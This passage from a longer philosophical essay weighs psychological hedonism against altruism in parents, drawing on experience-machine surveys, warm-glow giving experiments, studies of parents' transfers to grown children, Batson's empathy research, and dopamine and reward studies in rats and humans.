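In Rowland's survey, 73 of the 81 participants chose reality for Boris. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the study badly flawed because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. This criticism is fair, but Rowland also asked participants to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. If most had been indifferent, we would also expect a roughly even split. Since Boris lost no happiness by living in reality, the result shows only that most people value reality somewhat, not how much they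 value it.

The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to parents. Acceptance rose by 26 points when family and friends had already gone, which suggests that other people are much of the reason people stay in reality. A hedonist can reply that reality would be lonely without them, and the survey can't rule that out. But both groups could expect the machine to give them enhanced versions of the people they loved, and 58% of the first group still chose to stay out.

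In another study, Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill, and the share of people who accepted rose from 29% to 53%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the pill changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world. A parent who took it would still know that their child was ill. People may accept unwarranted good feelings more readily than false beliefs about their circumstances.

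### What happens after the parent's death

Real choices, as well as imaginary machines, can separate a parent's feelings from the child's welfare. Parents write wills, buy life insurance and choose guardians, though they can't hope to enjoy the results unless they expect to watch from an afterlife.

A hedonist will say that parents who provide for a child after their own death want the peace of mind it gives them while they are alive. To test this, suppose a dying parent can put money into a fund that will pay for the child's upbringing, but a clerical error will make the parent believe, for their last week, that the money is gone. Alternatively, the parent can leave the child with nothing and spend that week believing that the fund is safe. In either case, the parent forgets having made the choice. A parent who wants only peace of mind should leave the child with nothing.

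Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, explains how a desire like this might depend on pleasure without being a desire for pleasure. Someone can want world peace all their life and never see it. Garson suggests that such desires last because it is pleasant to imagine them coming true. "Reinforcement hedonism" is his term for the view that all our ultimate desires persist only through some such link with pleasure. He contrasts it with psychological hedonism as philosophers usually understand it, which he calls "inferential hedonism".

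Garson accepts the first and rejects the second. On his view, a parent can want the child to flourish after the parent's death for the child's own sake, even though the desire would fade if the thought of it gave the parent no pleasure. Reinforcement hedonism even allows people to want something they don't expect to enjoy, such as revenge. So the dying parent's choice of the fund would be evidence against inferential hedonism but not against reinforcement hedonism.

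### The pain of choosing

The hedonist's best reply to all of these cases is that the parent may pick the thriving child to escape the horror they feel at the thought of abandoning a child. The parent will forget the choice, but the altruistic option would still be the less painful one when the parent chooses it, whatever happens later.

Nozick anticipated this when he asked what a few moments of distress are "compared to a lifetime of bliss". This is a good answer to a hedonist who thinks people add up their feelings over a lifetime. Suppose that contentment is better than grief by 10 units a day, and that the horror of choosing takes away 1,000 units. Over forty years the contented parent gains 146,000 units, so the horror would decide the matter only if the parent discounted later feelings by more than about 1% a day. Such a parent would have little reason to book a summer holiday in winter,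 because they would give a feeling a year from now less than a fortieth of the weight of the same feeling today.

But people often let an immediate feeling outweigh a later one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions people who avoid the dentist, or who would love to see another continent but are too afraid to fly. A hedonist who thinks that present feelings move us, rather than lifetime totals, can accept Nozick's calculation of lifetime pleasure and still say that immediate horror determines the choice.

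Silverstein instead argues that we would feel distress before plugging in only because we already want more than artificial experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about a soldier who gives up his life, supposedly to avoid years of guilt. That guilt may depend on his already wanting to do what was right. This reasoning resembles Butler's argument about the pleasure of helping and has the same weakness, since the thought of an abandoned child might simply be unpleasant in the way a loud alarm is.

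A case avoids the hedonist's reply only if the selfish option is no more painful to choose than the other. Suppose the parent can take a pill that removes all horror at the thought of abandoning the child. If the parent takes it and still picks the thriving child, the horror can't have been the reason. If the parent picks the suffering child, we learn very little, because the pill may have removed the parent's concern along with the horror. A parent who cares about the child might well refuse the pill for fear of what they would do after taking it, but the hedonist will say they refused because the thought of taking it was horrible too.

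None of the surveys controls for this, and telling people to ignore their distress isn't enough. Rawlette (2010), in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us*, argues that our intuitions don't always respond to such stipulations, and that a case has to include concrete details that would make the feeling irrelevant. The Boris stories come closest to controlling for it, since respondents don't have to imagine climbing into the tank. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr describes people who refuse the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it. Their own distress might explain the difference, but so might greater caution about their own lives. Someone who says what would be best for Boris also doesn't have to act on the answer.

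These choices can show which outcome people endorse as their aim. Parents who say they would choose the thriving child do not want, for themselves as parents, contentment based on a false belief. That is evidence against a hedonist who claims to describe the aims people recognise on reflection, but weaker evidence against one who says that an unconscious desire for pleasure moves them. People can be mistaken about their own motives, and someone who accepts forty years of grief on a questionnaire does not have to live through it. To learn what moves people, we need choices in which helping requires a sacrifice and they have an easier way to feel better.

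## Experiments on giving, helping and parents' transfers

A donor who wants only that hungry people eat should be happy for somebody else to pay for the food. Economists therefore study motives by varying how much other people give to a cause and seeing how a person's own gift changes.

### Andreoni's model

Most of these experiments rely on a model that the economist James Andreoni published in 1989 and 1990. In the model, a donor's utility depends on three quantities:

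$$U = u(x, G, g)$$

Here $x$ is what the donor spends on themselves, $g$ is the donor's own gift, and $G$ is the total the cause receives from everyone, including $g$. Utility is a number that is higher for outcomes the donor prefers, and it needn't measure how the donor feels. A pure altruist cares about $x$ and $G$, but not about who gives. A donor with a pure warm-glow motive, in the economists' sense, cares about $x$ and $g$, but not $G$. An impure altruist cares about all three.

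Suppose a donor has an income of 100 and other people give 20 to the same cause. If the donor is a pure altruist with utility $\ln x + \ln G$, where $x$ is what the donor keeps and $G$ is the total the cause receives, the donor does best by giving 40, which makes $x$ and $G$ both 60. Now the government taxes the donor 10 and passes the money to the cause. The donor has 90 left and the cause already has 30, so the donor gives 30, and $x$ and $G$ are both 60 again. The donor has cut the gift by exactly the amount of the tax, which economists call complete crowding out.

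A donor with utility $\ln x + \ln g$ gives half of their income, whatever anyone else does. This donor gives 50 before the tax and 45 after it, and the total rises from 70 to 75.

| Utility | Gift before the tax | Gift after the tax | Change in total | Gift if a stranger gives the extra 10 instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln x + ln G | 40 | 30 | 0 | 35 |
| ln x + ln g | 50 | 45 | +5 | 50 |
| ln x + ln G + ln g | 63.8 | 56.1 | +2.3 | 62.6 |

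A person whose gift falls by less than the tax isn't a pure altruist, and they may not care about the cause at all, since a donor who cares only about their own gift also cuts it a little when the tax makes them poorer. Having a stranger give the extra 10 is a better test of concern for the cause. Someone who cares only about their own gift then has no reason to change it, while a pure altruist gives 5 less.

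### The feeling, the act and the outcome

Economists don't all mean the same thing by "warm glow". EconPort's handbook entry *Impure Altruism and Warm Glow* ties it to the act of giving, while Konow's *Mixed Feelings* (2006) calls it "a good feeling from giving". Evren and Minardi (2011) define it without mentioning feelings. In their theory, a person with a warm-glow motive likes to have selfish options available even when planning to act unselfishly, presumably because a gift means more if the giver could have kept the money.

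So a helper might ultimately want the feeling, the act or the outcome. Suppose the sick child's aunt offers to pay for the treatment. A parent who cares only about the outcome will accept. A parent who wants to be the one who provides for the child will be reluctant, even if they take no pleasure in paying and simply regard it as a duty. A parent who wants only a good feeling will accept if the feeling comes from seeing the child well, and refuse if it comes from having paid.

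Crowding-out experiments can therefore distinguish people who care about the act of giving from people who care about the outcome. But $G$ in Andreoni's formula could represent either the outcome or the pleasure of knowing about it, so the experiments can't separate those two motives.

### Gifts that make no difference

One way to look for a motive tied to the act is to make the gift useless to the charity. Crumpler and Grossman, in *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving* (2008), had 144 students at a university in Minnesota each choose one of ten charities, which the experimenters promised $10. Each student also received $10 and could pass any part of it to the charity, but the experimenters then reduced their own donation by the same amount. If a student passed on $2, the student went home with $8, and the charity received $2 from the student and $8 from the experimenters. (In the last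 session, both amounts were $15.)

A student who cared only about the charity's income should have kept everything. Crumpler and Grossman focused on the 102 students whose answers to a survey afterwards showed that they had understood the rules. Of these, 57% gave something, and the average gift, including those who gave nothing, was about a fifth of the money.

Confusion could have inflated giving, because a student who misunderstood the rules could err only by giving too much. In the later sessions, Crumpler and Grossman added a short quiz just before the decision to make clear that gifts would have no effect. Among students who understood the rules, 77% gave in the sessions without the quiz, and 51% still gave in the sessions with it. The drop suggests that some of the earlier givers hadn't fully taken in that their gifts would make no difference, though Crumpler and Grossman admit that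 the quiz might also have hinted that students were expected to keep the money.

Each dollar that a student gave did save the experimenters a dollar. Students might have given to help the experimenters, or to do what the experimenters seemed to want. *An Experimental Investigation of Intrinsic Motivations for Giving* (2011) repeated the design and added a treatment in which only the experimenters received the gifts, to measure generosity toward them separately.

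Crumpler and Grossman compare their result with other studies, in which donors gave charities between 30% and 49% of their money when the gifts made a difference. They infer that warm glow motivates a substantial part of all giving. The comparison is rough, since the studies had different participants and procedures. Their experiment also can't measure how much donors care about the outcome, because donors had no way to improve it. Suppose a hospital will treat a child whether or not the parents contribute to the bill. Many parents would contribute anyway, which would show that they like to pay a share but not how much they care for the child.

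### Books for a child

Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, allowed for both motives. They paired each of 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh with a different child, aged between 1 and 12, whose home had suffered severe fire damage. A foundation contributed a fixed amount toward books that the American Red Cross would give the child straight after the fire, and the student could add to that amount. The students knew that nobody else would buy books for that child, so each student determined the total.

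Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues designed the experiment this way because a single measurement of crowding out reveals little about a donor's motives. The third donor in the table above, who cares equally about $x$, $G$ and $g$, reduces their gift by about 77% of the tax when other people give 20. If other people give 200, the same donor reduces it by only about 60%, because the cause is already well funded and an extra dollar for it matters less. The donor then seems less altruistic, even though their values haven't changed. An earlier experiment by Bolton and Katok measured crowding out of about 74%, which many mixtures of motives could explain, including one with no concern for the outcome.

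Each student made six decisions, and the experimenters carried out one, chosen at random. The foundation gave $4, $10, $28 or $34, and the student had $40 or $46 to divide. To imitate a $6 tax, the experimenters compared a student's gift when the foundation gave $4 and the student had $46 with the gift when the foundation gave $10 and the student had $40. They made the same comparison for foundation gifts of $28 and $34. The results below account for students who gave nothing or everything.

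| Foundation's gift at the start | Fall in the student's gift per dollar of tax-funded giving | Complete crowding out? |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | 97 cents | Consistent with the data |
| $28 | 82 cents | Rejected (p = 0.034) |

When the child had few books, students behaved almost exactly like pure altruists. When the child had more, they seemed to care a bit more about their own gifts, as the impure-altruism model predicts, though the evidence for this change is not very strong (p = 0.07). But when the foundation gave more and students' own money stayed the same, students gave less, by about 64 cents per dollar when the child had few books and 42 cents when the child had more. People who cared only about their own act of giving wouldn't have reduced their gifts at all.

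Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues then estimated how much weight the average student put on each motive, using the utility function

$$U = (1-\alpha-\beta)\ln x + \alpha \ln G + \beta \ln g.$$

The weight on the child's total, $\alpha$, was 0.594, and the weight on the student's own gift, $\beta$, was 0.021, so the act of giving made up only about 3% of the combined weight. In separate fits of the formula for each student, 37 students cared only about the total, 33 cared about both and 8 cared only about their own gift. The remaining 7 made choices too extreme to classify, mostly because they gave all or nothing every time.

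These weights don't fit well with Crumpler and Grossman's result. If the charity's total is fixed, a person with the average Pittsburgh weights would give $\beta/(1-\alpha)$ of their money, or about 5%. The Minnesota students gave about 21%. A few people who care a lot about the act could explain part of the gap, because the mean individual weight on the act was 21% while the median was under 3%. The charitable cause may also matter. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues warn that their estimates are a poor guide to why people give to causes such as their old university. The child in their experiment, who has just lost everything in a fire, is much more like the sick child than a university is.

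Evidence from outside the laboratory seems less favourable to altruism. According to a review that Crumpler and Grossman cite, an extra dollar of government spending reduces private donations by between half a cent and 35 cents. But the large charities in such studies have many donors, so one person's gift hardly affects the total, and even someone who cares about the outcome has little reason to change their gift when the government spends more. In the Pittsburgh estimates, once others had given about $62 toward the books, concern for the child would no longer have affected how much a student changed their own gift when others gave another dollar. Parents are rarely in this position, because few other people are paying for their children.

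### Taxed gifts and voluntary gifts

A tax and a voluntary gift can have the same outcome, so differences in how people react to them may show what the act of giving adds. Harbaugh, Mayr and Burghart (2007), in *Neural Responses to Taxation and Voluntary Giving Reveal Motives for Charitable Donations*, gave 19 women $100 each and scanned their brains while they saw possible transfers to a local food bank. Half of the transfers were mandatory, like a tax, and the women could accept or reject the others. At the end, the experimenters carried out one randomly chosen transfer of each type.

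Activity in the ventral striatum, a brain area that also responds to money and food, increased when the food bank gained money, even when the transfer was mandatory. Harbaugh and colleagues called the ten women who responded more to the food bank's gains than to their own "altruists" and the other nine "egoists". The altruists accepted 58% of the voluntary transfers that cost them money, and the egoists accepted 31%. Voluntary transfers produced more activity in several reward areas than mandatory ones, and the women rated them about 10% more satisfying.

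The women could reject voluntary transfers, and they rejected 55% of those that would have cost them money, so they might have been more satisfied simply because they ended up with more money. But much of the difference remained when the researchers controlled for this. They conclude that people care about both the outcome and the act.

By "pure altruism", however, they mean getting satisfaction from the food bank's gains, whoever causes them. A hedonist expects exactly that satisfaction and will say that it is what the women wanted. The fact that brain responses predicted gifts doesn't settle this either, because people who enjoy good news about the food bank should give more whether they want the news or the food. (What activity in the striatum represents is a further problem.)

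It is also unclear which transfers count as a person's own act. Harbaugh and colleagues assume that a tax produces no warm glow because it is involuntary, but an experiment by Eckel, Grossman and Johnston, described by Crumpler and Grossman, suggests otherwise. Students divided money with a charity, starting from an allocation such as $15 for the student and $5 for the charity. Some saw only that allocation, while others learned that they had started with $20 and been taxed to fund the charity's share. Crowding out was complete among students who knew about the tax, and there was none among those who didn't. A pure altruist should have given the same amount in both cases. The students who knew about the tax may have counted it as their own gift and felt they had done their part.

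If so, complete crowding out doesn't always mean that givers care about the outcome. The Pittsburgh experiment largely avoids this problem, because the students saw only how much money they had and how much the foundation would give, and nothing suggested that the foundation's money had come from them. When the child had few books, they still reduced their gifts almost dollar for dollar.

Carpenter (2018), in *The Shape of Warm Glow*, varied the incentive to give in a real fundraiser and estimated how warm glow changes with the size of the gift. Among people who said that warm glow was their main motive, a larger gift brought more of it, but each additional dollar added less than the one before. This result depends on people's own reports of why they gave, and they may not know.

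### What parents give their grown children

Economists have tested the same model on parents, using real transfers of money. Suppose a parent earns $80, a grown child earns $20, and the parent cares equally about the logarithm of what each can spend. The parent gives the child $30, so that both have $50. If one dollar of income moves from the child to the parent, they earn $81 and $19, and the parent gives $31 so that both still have $50. An altruistic parent who is already giving the child money should therefore respond to such a shift by giving a full dollar more.

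Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff (1997), in *Parental Altruism and Inter Vivos Transfers*, tested this with data on parents and their adult children from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American families. "Inter vivos" transfers are those that parents make while they are alive. Allowing for differences in altruism between families, they estimated that if a dollar of income moved from the child to the parents, as in the example above, the parents would increase their transfer to the child by less than 13 cents.

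They regard this as a strong rejection of the altruism hypothesis. A warm-glow motive could explain the result. A parent who cared only about the act of giving, and always gave the child 13% of their income, would give 13 cents more after gaining a dollar and wouldn't respond to the child's loss. But parents who care about the outcome could also behave this way, for several reasons.

First, the child's spending may be the wrong outcome to look at. Suppose a parent pays for an adult child's operation, which costs $30. If the child then loses a dollar of income and the parent gains one, the operation still costs $30, so the parent would give nothing extra, even if they cared only about the child's health and their own spending.

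Altruistic parents may also limit what they give for the child's sake. If parents made up for every dollar that a child didn't earn, the child would have little reason to work. Parents with several children may want to treat them equally, which limits how much extra they can give in a year when one child earns less.

Kotlikoff, Razin and Rosenthal, in *A Strategic Altruism Model in Which Ricardian Equivalence Does Not Hold*, point out that children can bargain too, by threatening to refuse a parent's money. This gives the child some power over a parent who wants the child to have the money. How much each side gets then depends on how well each would do without an agreement, which depends on who had the income at first. Moving a dollar between them can therefore change what the child ends up with, even though the parent is altruistic.

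Finally, parents can give money during their lives or leave it as a bequest, as McGarry (1999) notes. A parent who doesn't yet know how a child's career will turn out may reasonably do little about one bad year and decide later how much to give, perhaps in a will. A study of gifts between living people would miss any such bequest.

Altonji and Villanueva, in *The Marginal Propensity to Spend on Adult Children*, estimate that parents pass on 2 to 3 cents of an extra dollar of lifetime resources in bequests and about 2 cents in gifts. Under the altruism model, the extra amount a child gets when the parents gain a dollar and the extra amount the child gets after losing a dollar must add up to a dollar. If the first is only about 5 cents, the second must be about 95 cents. Parents would then have to make up almost all of any loss their adult children suffered, which seems unlikely for most families.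 However, the estimate may include many parents who give nothing, and the prediction doesn't apply to them.

The 13-cent result is good evidence against a simple model in which parents pool the family's income and divide it by fixed weights, but much weaker evidence about what parents ultimately want. An adult child who loses a little income usually isn't in serious need, and parents might respond very differently to a child who was ill.

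### Feeling better when someone else helps

Psychologists have tried more directly to separate the outcome from the helper's own feelings. The social psychologist Daniel Batson, whose experiments Sober and Wilson found inconclusive, defended the empathy-altruism hypothesis, which holds that empathic emotion produces a desire to benefit the other person as an ultimate goal (Batson and Shaw 1991, *Evidence for Altruism*). The hypothesis is compatible with people who feel little empathy often helping for selfish reasons.

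Batson's method was to change the situation so that helping was no longer the best way to reach a particular selfish goal. In-Mind's *Altruism*, a magazine article on this research, gives the example of someone who may be showing interest to get a better grade. If the interest continues after the grades are in, the grade wasn't the ultimate goal.

If people help in order to stop feeling upset by someone else's suffering, they should help less when they can easily avoid that person. In one experiment, people could help a student named Carol, and some of them expected to see her again. According to an encyclopedia article, *Empathy altruism*, people with low empathy helped much less when they could easily avoid her, while people with high empathy helped at about the same rate either way.

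A hedonist can reasonably reply that avoiding Carol doesn't stop an empathic person from thinking about her. Helping might have been the only effective way for such a person to feel better, so the experiment may not have offered them an easy escape.

Another possibility is that empathic people want the glow of having helped. Batson and colleagues tested this in 1988, in the first of five studies, by measuring the mood of participants who had expected to help. Some of them learned that the other person's need had already been relieved without them. This news should have disappointed them if they wanted the satisfaction of helping, but pleased them as much as helping would have if they wanted the other person to be all right. Batson's team reported that highly empathic participants felt better when the need was relieved, whether or not they had relieved it themselves.

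This experiment is the laboratory version of the aunt who pays for the treatment, and it counts against the idea that empathic people care mainly about their own act. But it measured mood, and participants who felt better when they heard the good news may have wanted that good feeling all along. The experiment can't rule this out because the good outcome and the news of it came together.

*Empathic joy* is the pleasure of sharing in another person's improvement. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) describes three experiments that tested whether people help in order to get it. In one, participants could help a young woman in need, but only some expected to hear afterwards whether she had improved. People who help for empathic joy should help less when they don't expect to hear. In the other two, participants chose whether to get an update on a needy person's condition.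 Batson and his co-authors concluded that the results fit altruism better than a desire for empathic joy.

The table shows how three people with different motives should respond in these experiments.

| Situation | Wants to feel good about having helped | Wants the pleasure of good news | Wants the other person to be well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody else relieves the need | Disappointed | Pleased | Pleased |
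| Can help, but will never hear the result | Helps | Has little reason to help | Helps |
| Tries to help and fails, with a good excuse | Not much worse | Feels worse | Feels worse |

In *Mood Effects of Unsuccessful Helping*, Batson and Weeks (1996) tested the prediction corresponding to the last row, that empathic people will feel worse after failing to help even if the failure is fully justified. That would be hard to explain if they wanted only to avoid blame. It wouldn't show whether they wanted the outcome itself or good news about it, since the failure prevents both.

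Neither selfish motive alone matches the altruistic answer in all three rows, so a hedonist has to combine them. Someone who wanted both the satisfaction of helping and the pleasure of good news would be fairly pleased when somebody else helped, and would still have a reason to help without hearing the result. But they should be less pleased than if they had been the one to help, and less likely to help when no news was coming. The combined theory therefore predicts differences of degree, which small experiments could easily miss. A helper who will never hear the result can also enjoy imagining that it went well.

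Some psychologists argue instead that empathy makes people see the other person as partly themselves, which might be especially true of parents. This would complicate the claim that they are being altruistic, but it would give little support to hedonism, because a parent who sees the child as part of themselves may still want the child to recover and not just want to feel better.

A better version of the Carol experiment would offer empathic people an option closer to the drug, one they believed would end their distress completely while leaving the other person in need. If they still helped, even though helping was more burdensome, their choice would be hard to explain with ordinary hedonism, though a hedonist could still appeal to the fixed assumption that Stich describes.

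## What the brain's reward signal is about

In the food-bank study by Harbaugh and colleagues, a woman's ventral striatum became more active when the food bank gained money. That activity doesn't necessarily mean she felt a warm glow, because the striatum receives a lot of dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to one another, and most researchers who study emotion no longer think that dopamine causes pleasure. To learn anything about her motives from the scan, we need to know what the signal does, and whether wanting something and enjoying it are the same process.

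### Wanting and liking

In the mid-1990s, researchers found that the temporal-difference error, the gap between an old estimate of future reward and a new one, accurately describes how dopamine neurons fire. In *The Evaluative Mind*, Haas (2023) calls this arguably the most significant connection between reinforcement learning and the mammalian brain.

In the fever example, the prediction error at the child's recovery shrank as the agent came to expect it. If dopamine carries an error like this, a parent whose child recovers as expected should have little dopamine response to the recovery. Most of the response would come earlier, perhaps when the doctor prescribes a medicine that has always worked. Yet the parent may still be delighted when the fever breaks. The error also isn't a plausible final aim, because a parent who wanted as many positive errors as possible would have reason to keep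 expecting the worst.

*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes experiments that separate dopamine from pleasure more directly. Berridge and his colleagues at first accepted the usual view that dopamine produces the pleasure of food, drugs and sex. They measured a rat's pleasure by watching its face, since rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. If dopamine produced the pleasure, rats without it should have stopped licking their lips at sugar.

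Researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in rats' striatum. The rats then never ate, drank or sought any other reward on their own. But when the researchers put a sugar solution in their mouths, they licked their lips as usual, and they could still learn to dislike the taste. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food, but again didn't seem to change how much pleasure they got from it.

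Berridge concluded that dopamine produces "wanting", a pull toward a reward or the cues that predict it. He puts the word in quotation marks because the pull can occur without conscious desire. "Liking", the pleasure of getting the reward, depends on other circuits. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes them as a network of small "hedonic hotspots", more fragile than the large dopamine system. The same separation appears in people. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, can be apathetic about food and still give normal ratings to chocolate milkshakes.

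In another study that Robinson and Berridge report, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose had no detectable effect on their feelings or heart rate. The users said both buttons delivered a placebo and often insisted they were pressing them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

This result is a problem for the hedonist premise that people always choose the option whose prospect feels best, because these users reported no feeling that favoured either button. It also supports the possibility that a desire to help a child could lead to action without pleasure in between. But both buttons seemed worthless to the users, whereas a parent who decides to spend a night at the hospital knows what the choice is about. Pleasure may matter more in decisions like the parent's.

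### Stimulating the brain directly

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would work for electrical stimulation of certain parts of their brains, with no other reward. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* reports that in later experiments, rats ran uphill and leapt over hurdles to reach a lever that stimulated the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres running through the reward system. They also endured shocks from an electrified floor, and some pressed the lever for 24 hours or more, until they dropped from exhaustion. In an unpublished account, a monkey held on to its control so tightly that an air-force mechanic had to build a device to pull it away, using a motor that normally retracted an airplane's landing gear.

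Berridge's results suggest that the rats may have pressed because each pulse of current made them want the next one, whether or not they enjoyed any of them. If so, the pressing doesn't show that the rats had found what they had wanted all along, or that food had only been a way of getting it. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, a report on two patients, found that people too will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

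One human case closely resembles the choice between a drug and a sick child. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Doctors had implanted it to treat chronic pain, and she discovered that it also produced erotic sensations. According to a passage from the case report quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to increase the current.

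So direct stimulation of the reward signal can displace a person's concern for their family. But the woman also begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, and then demanded it back. By the end she had anxiety attacks and was almost completely inactive. If she had found that she cared more about the sensation than about her family, her pleas for help in stopping would be odd. The case is better evidence that stimulation can overpower a person's aims than that it reveals what those aims are. It is also a single case, and she didn't face an explicit choice between the stimulator and a child in danger.

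Drugs give us larger samples, though they reach the signal less precisely. Robinson and Berridge report that between 25% and 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and that fewer than 4% of people who receive opioids for pain develop problematic use. Most people who have had the direct reward therefore don't organise their lives around it. A hedonist can reply that these people feared the consequences, so the figures don't show what they wanted.

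### Pups and cocaine

Mattson and colleagues (2001), in *Comparison of two positive reinforcing stimuli*, trained rat mothers to associate one chamber with three pups and another with an injection of cocaine, then let each mother choose where to spend her time. Mothers tested eight days after giving birth preferred the pup chamber, while those tested on day 10 or day 16 preferred the cocaine chamber. These were group tendencies. Wansaw, Pereira and Morrell (2008), in *Characterization of maternal motivation in the lactating rat*, restate the result, saying that the larger subset preferred the pup chamber on day 8 and the majority preferred the cocaine chamber on day 16.

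A mother might spend less time with her pups as they get older because she cares about their welfare and they need her less. Evolution could also have produced this change by making young pups more rewarding than older ones. The pups in the experiment weren't in danger, so the mothers' choices didn't determine whether they lived or suffered. Even a mother who wanted only the reward signal would choose three young pups over a dose of cocaine if the pups set off a stronger signal.

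The result also depends on the dose. Pereira and Morrell (2020), in *Infralimbic Cortex Biases Preference Decision Making for Offspring over Competing Cocaine-Associated Stimuli*, chose a dose low enough that some mothers preferred cocaine and others preferred their pups. On day 8 they injected an anaesthetic to silence small parts of the prefrontal cortex for up to an hour. More mothers preferred the cocaine chamber when the injection silenced the infralimbic cortex, and none did when it silenced the neighbouring prelimbic cortex. Neither injection changed a mother's interest in cocaine or pups when the researchers offered only one of the two.

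That last finding separates how attractive each reward is from how the mother ranks them. The infralimbic cortex seems to help put pups ahead of cocaine when the two conflict. There may be a parallel in people, since Pereira and Morrell note that treatment for drug use generally works better for new mothers when it also supports their relationship with the baby. But the experiment doesn't show whether the ranking depends on the pups' welfare or on the reward the mother gets from them.

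Mothers will also press a lever to get pups. Jamieson and Kohl (2026) report in *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* that rats can press more for pups than for cocaine, and take this to show how pleasant pups are. On Berridge's distinction, lever pressing measures only how much the mother wants the pups. Measuring how much she likes them would require something like the lip-licking test.

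Jamieson and Kohl's review centres on the medial preoptic area, a part of the hypothalamus. When researchers damage this area, rat mothers stop retrieving pups, grooming them and building nests, though they can still move and perceive normally. The area receives information about the pups' smells, calls and touch. In a longstanding model, it then recruits dopamine neurons, which make the pups attractive to the mother.

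Dopamine in this system behaves much like a teaching signal. In female mice with no young of their own, dopamine neurons respond most strongly when the mouse touches a pup, and the response shrinks as she gets better at retrieving pups. Silencing these neurons during contact makes her worse at retrieving pups later. So a weak response in a practised mouse needn't mean she has stopped wanting the pups.

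Researchers can also switch on part of the parenting circuit directly. *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting* (2025) found that activating one group of hypothalamic cells made virgin female mice behave more like parents. Activating this group also activated parenting cells in the preoptic area when no pups were around. In mothers, the share of those parenting cells that were active rose from about 8% to about 48%. Stimulating the medial forebrain bundle, by contrast, makes a rat work for more stimulation.

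The circuit is also consistent with a hedonist parent who helps to stop feeling bad. Pup distress calls activate cells in the mother's lateral habenula that are linked to unpleasant states and are also active when she retrieves pups, so she might fetch a pup to end an unpleasant noise. But Jamieson and Kohl note that depriving a mother of any one sense has little effect on her responses to her young. If she were only trying to stop the noise, a mother who couldn't hear should lose interest in the pups. To explain why she doesn't, a hedonist would have to find an unpleasant smell or touch that she is also trying to escape.

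### The signal as the target

None of these studies settles what serves as reward in people. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk given in May, De Font-Reaulx (2026) explains why the question is hard. A standard learning machine uses one number both to update its estimates and as the quantity whose expected total it tries to maximise. A brain signal that does the updating has to be simple and mostly innate, but people try to achieve things like truth, fairness and the wellbeing of their children. De Font-Reaulx calls this the puzzle of reward.

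According to nativism, the reward is the innate signal. Food, sex and bodily harm trigger it without prior learning, and other things, such as a $20 bill, acquire value by predicting them. This view fits the learning theory well, because a learner has to start with something it didn't learn. The brain also has suitable machinery, since the hypothalamus sends signals about hunger and fatigue to dopamine neurons.

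De Font-Reaulx raises two objections to the view that people pursue the reward signal. The first is that love and science would then be only ways of getting the signal, which is what many people dislike about psychological hedonism. The second is that the best possible life would consist of pressing a button to produce the signal, yet we regard pressing it as a sickness and can resist doing so when we think about it.

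A nativist can reply that people innately respond to more than food, sex and harm. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) cites evidence that very young children in every culture studied help others and seek bonds with adults without being taught to. Adults might similarly have an innate response to a smiling baby, so a parent's love would not have to be a means of getting food. But even then, the parent would still want the baby's smile for the sake of the reward signal.

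A better reply is to give up the claim that the signal is the target. Like the agent in the fever example, a parent's brain could use an innate signal to learn and then rank outcomes by what it has learned, without ranking the signal. This avoids the button problem, but nativism then becomes only a theory of how people learn, and we still need an account of what they pursue.

### Acquired aims as the target

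On the goal-based view, reward is achieving aims that a person has acquired, such as having their children flourish. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, start from what they call the reward paradox. A video game awards points, but an animal in nature gets no score. It gets only sensations, such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, and has to work out their value for itself. That value also varies with a person's state and commitments. A hamburger is worth less to someone who is nervous about an exam, and less still to a vegetarian.

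Their solution borrows from theories of hunger and thirst. The body has set points, such as a normal temperature, and a drive is the gap between the set point and the current state. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people acquire further set points for things like money, moral worth or a career. Reward is then the amount by which an action brings a person closer to their set points. In a simple version,

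$$R = D_{\text{before}} - D_{\text{after}}, \qquad D = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i^* - x_i)^2}$$

where $x_i$ is the person's current position on one dimension and $x_i^*$ is the set point.

Suppose a parent has set points of 10 for the child's health and 10 for their own rest. The child's health is 4 and the parent's rest is 8, so the distance from the set points is $\sqrt{36 + 4}$, or about 6.3. Treatment would raise the child's health to 10, but a night at the hospital would lower the parent's rest to 6. The distance would fall to 4, giving a reward of about 2.3. The drug changes neither number, so it brings no reward. In this respect the account differs from the version of nativism on which the signal is the target.

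The false report is more troublesome. In Juechems and Summerfield's model, a person's position is an internal state that the brain updates from observations. Once the parent believed the report, their internal figure for the child's health would be 10 and their rest would still be 8. The distance would fall to 2 and the reward would be about 4.3, more than the treatment brings. To describe a parent who wants the child to be well, the model therefore needs an added rule that the parent judges the plan by what they now know it would do to the child and ignores what they would later believe.

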